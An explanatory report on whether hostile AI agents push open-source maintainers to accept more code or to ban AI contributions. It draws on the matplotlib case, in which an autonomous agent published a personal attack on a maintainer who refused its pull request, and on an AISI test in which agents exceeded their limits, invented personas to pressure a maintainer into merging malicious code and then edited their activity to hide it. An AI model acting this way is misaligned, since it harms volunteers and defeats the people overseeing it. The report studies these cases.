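# Do hostile AI agents make gatekeepers stricter? Bans on AI-generated contributions in open source and bug bounties

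## Who decides what enters shared software, and how AI changed their work

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change under the terms of a licence. Programmers build much of it in public, often without pay, and take contributions from strangers. Online banking, shopping and government services rely on it, according to Technology Decisions' *AI slop and the Aussie devs fighting to maintain open source*. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who review proposed changes and decide which to accept. Since 2025 a growing share of the submissions they receive has come from AI tools, and in February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library, who had refused its code. Fear of such attacks could lead maintainers either to give in to AI agents or to ban AI contributions.

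### From issue to merge

A project usually keeps its code in a repository on a hosting site, most often GitHub. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a public note describing the problem. That person or someone else then writes a fix. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes what happens next when the person who wrote the fix is an outsider. Outsiders typically have no write access to the repository, so they submit a pull request, a proposed change that one or more maintainers review before it enters the project's code. The maintainers may ask questions, request corrections or close the pull request. If they are satisfied, they merge it, which adds the change to the shared code, and every user gets it in the next release.

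Some projects start filtering contributions earlier. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the written rules of 67 prominent projects and communities, gives the example of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its maintainers want every pull request tied to an issue that somebody can act on, so that people can debate whether a change should be made before anyone has to read the code.

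Reviewers also judge whether code fits the project's conventions and design, as well as whether it runs. Earlier research that Raskin and colleagues cite found that a contributor's reputation and responsiveness also affect the outcome. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said that the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

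Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but made under 2% of commits, the recorded changes that form a project's history. Regular contributors make nearly all the others and also review strangers' work. A small library can be part of thousands of products whose makers rarely look at it, so one volunteer's decision to merge a change can affect millions of people.

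### Security reports and bug bounties

A gatekeeper is anyone whose approval a submission needs. Maintainers are gatekeepers, and so are security triagers, who sort incoming reports of security flaws.

Unlike a pull request, a security report may contain no code, only a claim that an attacker could exploit some flaw. The triager has to check the claim, often by trying to reproduce the problem. Projects commonly receive these reports privately, to avoid tipping off attackers, and can't leave them waiting as they can a pull request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, investigate security reports ahead of other work, and Yang and colleagues quote their complaint that invented problems keep them from the real ones.

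Money changes the sums further. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. If a report costs the sender $c$ to produce and has a probability $p$ of earning a reward $B$, it is worth sending whenever $pB > c$. Take a reward of $500 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of success: the report is worth sending if it costs less than $5 of the sender's time. That ruled out most bad reports when a plausible one took an afternoon to write. It rules out very little when an AI system can write one in a minute, and the triager's time doesn't appear in the sender's calculation at all. (curl's maintainers ended their own bounty in January 2026.)

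Pull requests normally earn no money, but they give contributors visibility. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), programmers describe people who collect accepted contributions to pad their CVs.

### What AI did to the cost of submitting

For most of open source's history, the effort needed to contribute filtered out some submissions before they reached gatekeepers. Ashley Wolf, who directs open-source programmes at GitHub, traces how this changed in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. (The title refers to 1993, when a seasonal influx of newcomers to the Usenet forums became permanent.) In the mailing-list era, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's habits, format a patch correctly and argue for it. This kept out some careless work, but also many people who would have been useful. The pull request made contributing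 easier, and projects grew. Generative AI has now cut the time needed to produce a contribution to seconds, while in Wolf's account reviewing one takes as much effort as before.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that supports cloud software projects, published a post about the AI policy of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules in cloud systems. The post begins with a message in the maintainers' chat reporting that someone had opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. A person had to read and understand each one, check it for correctness and security, and consider whether the project could maintain the code for years. Most would need comments or questions, and more than one reviewer. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every request, the 20 requests would take 20 hours of reviewers' time.

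The maintainers wondered in the chat whether bots had produced the batch, and the post doesn't establish whether they had. The reviewers' workload was much the same either way, because they had to start reading the batch before they could know whether any of it was worth reading. One of them found the number alone discouraging.

Afroz and colleagues used a statistical model of activity in 294 widely used projects in 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, then compared the forecast with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8% above forecast, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects, which is fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged was only about 1% below forecast overall, but it was 18% below, or roughly nine percentage points, for people who had submitted exactly one pull request to a project. Afroz and colleagues attribute these changes to AI, but this is an inference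 because they had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for a narrower category: pull requests that somebody had labelled or retitled as AI slop, meaning low-quality AI output that looks plausible and takes a reviewer time to dismiss. They found 62 opened in January 2026 and 335 in July. Only 76 of the repositories had any, and two of those accounted for about 42% of the total. The count misses slop that maintainers closed without labelling it, and some of the rise may just reflect maintainers taking up the label, so it is a poor guide to the overall volume. It does suggest that the problem is very unevenly spread across repositories. The median flagged request added only 33 lines, so size can't be the main complaint.

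Reviewers can use AI too, and *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot reviewer takes some of the load off maintainers. The same study found that contributors handed more of their own submissions to automated agents, more pull requests failed, and, after initial enthusiasm, contributions fell below those of a control group. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It is fair to say that review stayed slow for projects that rely on people to judge strangers' code, although some of the reading can now be automated.

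### Who answers for the code, and what the rules forbid

The term "AI contribution" covers both AI-assisted work and work submitted by autonomous agents. AI-assisted work is made partly with AI tools by a person who submits it and takes responsibility for it. That person may have typed all of the code or almost none, but they answer reviewers' questions about it. An autonomous agent is an AI system that submits work and replies to people without a human approving each step. The person who started it may not be reading the discussion.

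Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not grounds for rejection. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would respond during review and own the code afterwards. The survey grouped agents' work with heavily AI-assisted work, so it can't show how much of the remaining reluctance concerns agents in particular. Reviewers often can't tell the two apart either. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined.

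The written rules fall into two broad types. Blanket bans exclude AI-generated contributions whatever their quality. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, decline any contribution they believe includes or derives from AI output. Conditional policies permit AI use on terms such as disclosure, human review and human responsibility. Contributors to llama.cpp, a program for running language models, may use AI only to assist them and must disclose it. Kyverno also has a conditional policy, which came with the slogan "Own your commit" from the project's founder, Jim Bugwadia, meaning that whoever submits a change must understand it and take responsibility for it.

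Some rules don't fit neatly into one type. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes AI-written code to be tainted, but its core team can approve exceptions in writing. That is close enough to a ban that this report counts it as one. A rule that bars fully autonomous agents but lets people use AI tools is conditional, however strictly a project enforces it. Some projects close pull requests to all outsiders, an option now built into GitHub, which also blocks human work. Blanket bans are a minority of the written policies that Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) collected in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

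### Chilling effect and tightening

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), a civil rights organisation challenged Louisiana officials who had arrested its leaders under anti-subversion statutes, raided its offices and taken its files. A state judge threw out the arrest warrants, but the officials kept threatening to prosecute, and the organisation alleged that this was scaring away members and donors. The Court held that a prosecution can chill speech whether or not it is likely to succeed, because people stay quiet to avoid the ordeal.

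In law, the concept of a chilling effect is tied to the state. Youn (2013) defines it as government action that indirectly deters a speaker from using the First Amendment's constitutional protections of speech and association. *Chill*, a recent law review article, treats the concept as specific to free-speech law. Other definitions are broader. Open Society Foundations' *The Concept of Chilling Effect* (2021) still requires state action but includes people who neglect professional duties for fear of smear campaigns. Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, extends the idea to companies and online mobs.

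Applying the term "chilling effect" to maintainers is a further stretch, since no government is involved when an AI agent attacks one of them, but the mechanism carries over. Here, a chilling effect means that maintainers refrain from refusing a submission, though they are entitled to refuse it, because they fear retaliation. Retaliation is harm inflicted on someone because they refused, such as a public attack on their reputation. As with the Louisiana prosecutions, the attack can have this effect without convincing anybody, as long as it is unpleasant enough that the next maintainer would rather merge the code than go through it.

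Tightening is the opposite response, in which gatekeepers make their rules stricter because of hostility or pressure. Does fear of retaliation lead them to accept more contributions, or to refuse all contributions of that kind?

A blanket ban on AI contributions is the opposite of a chilling effect only if fear or hostility helped cause it. If a project bans AI code because its lawyers worry about copyright, the ban is strict but isn't evidence about fear in either direction. Neither is a conditional policy like Kyverno's, which its maintainers attribute to the limits of human attention. Evidence that hostility influenced a decision would include a maintainer naming an attack as a reason, or a rule changing soon after an attack with no better explanation available.

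A search through published policies and blog posts will find tightening, where it exists, much more readily than chill. A ban is a public document, usually with a date and often with reasons, but when a maintainer is deterred from refusing a contribution, the result looks just like an ordinary merge. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). According to MTSU's *Chilling Effect*, it rejected activists' suit over army surveillance of political protesters partly because people willing to sue in public had clearly not been chilled. Maintainers who write openly about being attacked were likewise not silenced, whatever the attacks did to others.

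## The matplotlib case: an AI agent attacks the maintainer who refused its code

Matplotlib, a Python library, gets about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, refused a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Within eight hours of submitting the code, the agent had published an article attacking Shambaugh's character.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts under the same title give the fullest account of what happened. He was the target, so his posts aren't a neutral record. But he published the agent's activity data and its operator's statement alongside his own interpretation, and much of the exchange took place in public on GitHub.

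### An issue reserved for newcomers

Shambaugh had found a possible speed-up in matplotlib's code. He explains in the second post that writing up the issue, describing the solution and running the benchmarks took him longer than making the change would have. He left the change undone on purpose. The issue carried the label "good first issue", which matplotlib uses for small, well-documented tasks that give newcomers a way into the project.

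An account called crabby-rathbun then opened pull request 31132, which claimed to make the code faster in the way the issue described. Willison (2026), a programmer who linked to Shambaugh's first post on 12 February, thought the request was clearly AI-generated and noticed a suspicious run of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile. The emoji suggested a link to OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier for running AI agents on one's own computer. Its users give an agent an initial personality and can then leave it alone for days. Shambaugh writes that matplotlib's maintainers had until then mainly dealt with people pasting in AI output, and that fully autonomous agents were only just starting to turn up.

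Shambaugh closed the request with a short comment saying that the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He didn't discuss the code's quality. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, gave a longer explanation in the thread, partly about workload. Fuqua's *agentic smack down* quotes him as writing that "agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

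### The attack and the apology

The agent replied in the thread with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post began by claiming that Shambaugh had found nothing wrong with the code and had closed the request because an AI agent had submitted it, which was close to the truth. Most of the rest was about his motives. The agent had gone through his past contributions, which included performance improvements, and it presented him as a hypocrite. It blamed the refusal on insecurity and a fear that AI would make him redundant, and called it discrimination. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the internet for personal information about him and stated invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

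Shambaugh compares the attack to blackmail and mentions tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models threatened to expose affairs to avoid being shut down. The comparison is loose, because a blackmailer makes a threat before the victim decides and offers silence if the victim complies. The agent published its post after Shambaugh had refused its code, and nothing in his account suggests that it threatened him first. The post could still shame him into reopening the request, which he thinks was its purpose, and other maintainers could read it as a warning.

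Shambaugh stood by the refusal in a long and rather mild reply in the thread. He called the agent's post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR [pull request] closed" and held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. At first, he treated the agent more leniently than he would have treated an abusive person. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. He also asked AI agents to stop commenting on the project's AI policy, which the maintainers were still discussing and expected to adapt as AI improved.

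The agent then apologised in the thread and in a new blog post. It left the original attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. The site later retracted the article and admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that someone asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up because his blog blocks AI scrapers. The fabricated quotations remain in archived copies, and some readers took the retraction to mean that the underlying story was false.

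### The operator's account

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in his fourth post. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Scheduled reminders prompted it to look for bugs, write fixes, open pull requests and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub. Those instructions made a post about the refusal likely, but they don't explain the post's tone.

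The operator's day-to-day messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before it was published, and claims to have reacted to the later complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it appears in a list of things the operator claims not to have done, so a "not" is probably missing. The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

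OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The version the operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't be an asshole". It also told the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech, refuse to "stand down" when right, and push back against anyone trying to intimidate it.

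Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, but he found no sign of any here. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added to the file. A person may have written them, or the agent may have added them itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh sees signs of both, because some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like AI prose.

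### How autonomous the agent was

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's GitHub activity. The account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this stretch. In his third post, Shambaugh takes the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously when it published the attack.

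By the fourth post, he thought there was a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without its operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. He put the chance that the operator had directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that the "agent" was really a person posing as one at 5%.

The activity record counts mainly against a person posing as an agent, since a person wouldn't type at regular intervals for 59 hours. It barely helps to choose between the other two explanations, because an agent would leave much the same trace whether or not its operator stepped in at hour eight. The operator usually steered the agent with a few words at a time, so one short message asking for a post about Shambaugh would have been enough, and that message wouldn't appear in the GitHub data.

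Some of Shambaugh's other evidence is relevant to the operator's role. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. The original post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising closely. In a later comment, the agent claimed that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. Shambaugh gives this claim little weight because the agent also seemed to claim, in the same comment, that it had deployed itself.

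There are also reasons to doubt the operator's account. The operator is anonymous, had an incentive to play down their part, could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and waited six days before speaking up. Shambaugh accepts that the statement and the SOUL.md file could both be made up. Logs of the messages between the operator and the agent would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

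The 75% is therefore one well-informed person's judgement, and the case doesn't prove that an AI agent retaliated unprompted. Shambaugh thinks this matters less than people assume. If the operator gave the order, then a hidden person can now harass strangers easily and at scale, which he finds no more reassuring. That seems right for a maintainer deciding whether to refuse the next pull request, who would face the same post either way. Whether the operator gave the order matters more to anyone trying to prevent such attacks, because the threat of punishment might stop an operator from ordering one but is less likely to deter an operator who has stopped reading what the agent writes.

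### What the attack achieved

The attack didn't get the code merged. The maintainers had first refused it because of who submitted it. After further discussion, they decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from anyone. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would have wasted the same effort on the issue, and that rejecting the request on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another replied that a human would at least have learned from the feedback.

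Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where people had read his own post or the full thread. The figure is his impression, and commenters may not be typical of readers. But if he is right about the pattern, the share must have been higher than a quarter among commenters who had seen only the agent's version.

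He called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post but wrote in the second that it "has been effective". The two statements are consistent, because the attack failed to change the project's decision but turned some strangers against him. He also worried about later effects, for instance that an employer's chatbot might find the agent's post while screening a job application and report him as prejudiced.

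Shambaugh credits his resilience largely to preparation. He had recognised the author as an AI agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive person might come after him, and he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' records and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to spend hours that day writing a public reply. A maintainer without those advantages, or with something embarrassing to hide, would have been in a worse position. Shambaugh believes that the same attack "would be effective today against the right person", but his own case can't test how other people would behave.

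### Whether matplotlib changed its rules

Matplotlib's maintainers had restricted AI contributions before the agent submitted its code. In the *Contributing guide* for release 3.10.1, they advised people to be wary of posting AI output as comments and required anyone who used AI on a change to understand it fully and be able to explain why it was correct. A copy of the guide from 21 November 2025 shows that they had since prohibited posting AI output as comments and reserved the right to "rigorously reject" low-value contributions that looked AI-generated. They gave the limited time of core developers as their reason.

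The attack can't have caused the policy, because Shambaugh was already applying it when he closed the pull request. He was also following the maintainers' understanding that this issue was for people.

The explicit rule against agents is harder to date. The November text doesn't mention them. On 23 February 2026, a contributor to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, called a vote on adopting matplotlib's AI policy almost word for word. The proposed text made it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents, and offenders risked a ban or a report to GitHub. Matplotlib's maintainers must have added this clause in the three months between those dates, which is also when the attack happened.

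The clause may have come before the attack, because Shambaugh describes matplotlib's policy in his first post as requiring a human in the loop for any new code, which goes a little further than the November wording. Even if the maintainers added the clause afterwards, the arrival of OpenClaw agents in the weeks before the attack would be enough to explain it. The call for a vote at NuttX didn't mention the attack either. In reply, Jehudi (2026) thought the clause was too strict, because people who write their own code might reasonably have an agent submit it. Jehudi proposed letting maintainers ban people for low-value automated submissions without forbidding automation itself.

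The guide had changed again by the June 2026 release. Under Matplotlib's current rules, outside bots and agents may not open issues, submit pull requests or post comments. Contributors may not use AI to solve problems that they couldn't solve without it, and the pull request form asks whether and how they used it. Maintainers also close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues, a rule the November guide didn't have. The guide still permits AI use under certain conditions, and its tone is otherwise friendlier. The heading "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage" has become "Use of Generative AI", and the maintainers now list acceptable uses, such as understanding existing code, getting ideas for a solution and translating comments.

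The rule on good first issues fits the February case so closely that the case probably influenced it. But the agent had taken a task meant for a newcomer, which would have been reason enough for the rule even if the agent had accepted the refusal. The maintainers don't mention the attack in the guide, and they still justify rejecting low-value AI work by the limited capacity of core developers, much as they did in November. Matplotlib is therefore weak evidence that hostility makes gatekeepers stricter. It is better evidence that one public attack needn't make them more lenient, since the maintainers upheld the refusal and their later rules still excluded agents.

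## The view that retaliation will make gatekeepers give way

Shambaugh refused the agent's code and his fellow maintainers backed him, but he doesn't expect everyone to hold out, warning that "the next thousand people won't be ready". If he is right, some maintainers will accept code they would otherwise refuse, because refusing has become risky.

### Why a volunteer might give way

An employee who turns down a supplier usually has the support of a company, often including lawyers and press staff. A volunteer maintainer refuses strangers in public, often under their own name, and handles the consequences in their spare time. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* compares this with the position of actuaries, tentatively supposing that if AI agents began completing exams on actuaries' behalf, the profession would quickly identify and discipline whoever had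 created them. An open-source project can block an account, but it has no professional body to report the owner to and may never learn who the owner is.

Matplotlib had several maintainers who could support Shambaugh, but many projects have only one or two. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), AI-written reports have so far mostly hit the most popular projects, which have more people and money to deal with them. James Ranson, who maintains Trickster, told Axios that "we're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this". He meant the flood of poor reports, so his remark isn't evidence that maintainers fear personal attacks. But a maintainer who already struggles to answer reports will also struggle to find time to defend their reputation.

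AI agents make such attacks easy. Shambaugh argues that one malicious person could previously ruin a few lives at a time, whereas someone with a hundred agents could affect thousands of people. By February 2026, the software for running these agents was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no company could switch them all off. It is also hard to find out whose computer an agent is running on. Shambaugh at first called this impossible in practice. That was a little too strong, because he later found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, which he kept to himself. But the operator came forward by choice and never gave a name. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that because blackmail requires intent, a person who had merely told an agent to contribute code might not be liable for threats it made.

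An accusation also takes far less work to publish than to answer. MJ Rathbun produced its posts too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand, whereas Shambaugh needed hours to reply. Readers can't check every claim, and he blames this for much of the agent's support. He thinks a clean record offers little protection, since an agent can invent an accusation and add a generated picture. He asks how many people would pay $10,000 to suppress even a false story about an affair. Merging a doubtful pull request would be a much smaller sacrifice for most of them.

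Better safeguards from AI companies would probably make these attacks rarer but not end them. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, describes the matplotlib attack as a new type of harassment that harms volunteers, and he thinks better safeguards on AI platforms could prevent it. Shambaugh is less hopeful. He writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce such a post through their own websites, but those safeguards don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

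### A worked decision

A small calculation shows how fear can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the code. All the numbers are fictional. Suppose a maintainer thinks that a submission has a probability of 0.6 of being sound. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is sound and costs 20 if it isn't, because somebody will have to find and repair the damage. Refusing it is worth 0. The expected value of accepting is

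$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2,$$

so the maintainer refuses. Now add a 10% chance that refusing brings an attack with a harm of 30. Refusing is then worth $-0.1 \times 30 = -3$. Accepting is still worth $-2$, so it now looks better, although the code is exactly as doubtful as before.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the submission is sound, $q$ the probability of retaliation after a refusal, and $H$ the harm it would do. With the same payoffs, accepting is the better choice when

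$$30p - 20 > -qH.$$

Without a threat, the maintainer accepts a submission only if $p$, the chance that it is sound, is above two-thirds. With the threat in the example, $p$ only has to be above about 0.57. The threat therefore changes the maintainer's decision only for submissions between those two values. Accepting a submission with a 0.3 chance of being sound is worth $-11$, so the maintainer would still rather reject it and risk the attack.

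The threat looks fairly weak in that calculation because it assumes that the maintainer feels all the harm from bad code. Much of that harm falls on users, while the attack falls on the maintainer alone. If the maintainer gives the benefits and harms of the code only a quarter of their full weight, the standard stays at two-thirds without a threat. With the same threat as before, it drops to about 0.27, and the maintainer accepts code that is probably faulty. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it doesn't require the maintainer to be a coward or to misjudge the code.

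The 10% chance of an attack is probably too high. MJ Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects and attacked nobody else, and public attacks after a refusal seem to be rare. If the chance were 1%, the harm from an attack would have to exceed 200, ten times the harm from accepting bad code, before fear changed the decision. But a frightened maintainer may overestimate the chance, especially just after a widely reported attack.

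The example also leaves out some of the maintainer's options, such as asking for changes, passing the request to a colleague or not replying. It covers only one decision, so it ignores the possibility that giving in once will invite more threats. That possibility is a reason for precommitment, which means binding oneself to a rule in advance.

### Pressure on a tired maintainer

People successfully pressured a maintainer before AI agents could. Many Linux systems rely on code from xz Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts that Lasse Collin maintained it alone in his own time for years, and that other people's patches often sat waiting. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan exploited this.

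Jia Tan began sending small, harmless patches in October 2021. The following April, an account called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work wasn't being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. In June, Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared, and that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care, and pointed out that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". An account called Dennis Ens then sympathized about his health and, in the same message, suggested that he hand over part of the work.

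Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could merge code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. The programmer Andres Freund discovered it and warned the public on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems.

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, treats them and Jia Tan as three identities pushing for a handover. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Similar addresses were used in March 2024 to urge Debian, a Linux system, to adopt the newest backdoored release.

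Cox concludes that the pressure on Collin worked. It probably helped, but Jia Tan had also been useful to him. In May 2022, before the harshest messages arrived, Collin wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, and he gave his own limited resources as the reason. He might have shared control with a capable helper even if nobody had complained.

Nobody openly threatened Collin, either. The accounts criticised him publicly, but they relied mostly on persuasion and on his sense that he was letting people down. He had been slow to deal with Jia Tan's patches but hadn't refused them. The case is good evidence that persistent pressure can help get an exhausted volunteer to give way, but we can only guess whether fear of an attack would also have worked on him.

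Such campaigns continued. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions a joint warning from OpenSSF and OpenJS, two open-source organisations, about similar takeover attempts against JavaScript projects. But the xz campaign took patience. Eight months passed between Kumar's first complaint and Jia Tan's first direct merges, and somebody had to maintain several personas. AI agents could do much of that work at little cost.

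### An AI agent with invented supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent tried a similar tactic during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters for a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

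In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

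Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, though nobody had specifically forbidden it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the task's limits. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still misbehaved. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

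The maintainer's refusal is only modest evidence against the view that gatekeepers will give way. The agents' unauthorised activity lasted about four days, so it didn't test a long campaign like the one Collin faced. The code was also malicious, which gave the maintainer an unusually strong reason to refuse. AISI describes deception and social pressure but doesn't mention threats of retaliation. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

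The incident matters more because it shows how easily agents can apply pressure. An agent invented its own supporters while pursuing a task that had nothing to do with winning over maintainers. Few human attackers would have gone to that trouble for a little-known library. If agents start doing this outside tests, a maintainer of even a small project could refuse one request and face what looks like a crowd of dissatisfied users.

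### Why silent compliance would be hard to observe

There appears to be no documented case of a maintainer accepting AI-generated work out of fear. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has entries on the fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh and on the AISI tests, but neither involved a maintainer who gave in.

In *AI agent seemingly tries to shame open source developer*, a discussion on the Godot game engine's forum, one commenter joked that people should approve every pull request to avoid offending the machine. A commenter elsewhere wrote that they would probably have answered MJ Rathbun as respectfully as Shambaugh did, for fear that it or other bots would become more malicious. This anecdote concerns only the tone of a refusal. Shambaugh himself was polite for a different reason. He wrote his reply mostly for future agents that might read the page,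 hoping to teach them how to behave and contribute usefully.

There may be no known cases because nobody gives in, or because those who do give in keep quiet. If Shambaugh had merged the code, the agent would have had no refusal to write about, and there would have been no public attack. An agent could also threaten a maintainer by email, and a maintainer who complied would have little reason to say so, because users might lose trust in the project and others might try the same threat.

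Some maintainers might not realise that fear had influenced them. In the worked example that gives full weight to the code's costs, the threat changes the decision only for borderline submissions, and there are honest reasons for accepting those. A nervous reviewer could judge a doubtful change a little more kindly and sincerely believe it was good enough to accept. Others might stop reviewing altogether. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog claims to have deleted a social media page because a stalker had set 300 bots on it. The commenter wasn't writing as a maintainer, and nobody has verified the story, but if a volunteer left a project for similar reasons, others could easily assume they had lost interest.

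Merge statistics would probably miss a small effect. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that a fifth of agents' submissions are borderline and that maintainers accept a tenth of those only out of fear. The overall merge rate would rise by two percentage points. Improvements in AI-written code could easily cause a rise of that size, as could a change in which projects the agents approached. Researchers would also have trouble identifying the agents' submissions, since contributors seldom disclose their use of AI.

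Researchers could ask maintainers directly in anonymous surveys, although they would miss anyone who hadn't noticed the influence. Agents' records might reveal more. AISI could reconstruct its agents' failed attempts because it had transcripts of the runs, which would also have shown a maintainer giving in. Private operators may have similar records but little incentive to publish them. Even public evidence can take time to recognise. The messages pressing Collin were on an open mailing list for almost two years before the discovery of the backdoor gave people a reason to reread them.

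## The view that hostility makes gatekeepers close the door

Persistent critics can wear down a maintainer who decides case by case, as they probably did with Lasse Collin. A rule announced in advance, such as a refusal to take any AI-generated code, leaves them much less to argue about. Hostile agents might therefore make gatekeepers stricter. Strictness could be a sensible response to threats, or people under pressure might fall back on it whether or not it helps.

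### How binding oneself can defeat a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for precommitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer says $16,000 is their limit, the seller can dismiss that as a bluff. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that loses them $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying even a dollar more would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

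Someone facing a threat can use the same trick by becoming unable to comply. Schelling's example is the compulsory secret ballot. Voters can't prove how they voted, so there is little point in threatening them.

An open-source project can't keep its refusals secret, but it can take the decision away from individual reviewers. If the project refuses all AI-generated code, a threatened reviewer can truthfully reply that they have no power to merge the change. This works less well for a sole maintainer, because an attacker knows the maintainer can remove the rule.

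The rule can deter attackers only if they know about it, believe it and care whether their code gets in. Carrying out the kind of threat Schelling describes also usually leaves the threatener worse off, which gives them a reason to back down if the target won't. An AI agent can write and publish an attack with almost no effort or expense, so it may go ahead even when it has nothing left to gain.

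### From one decision to a rule

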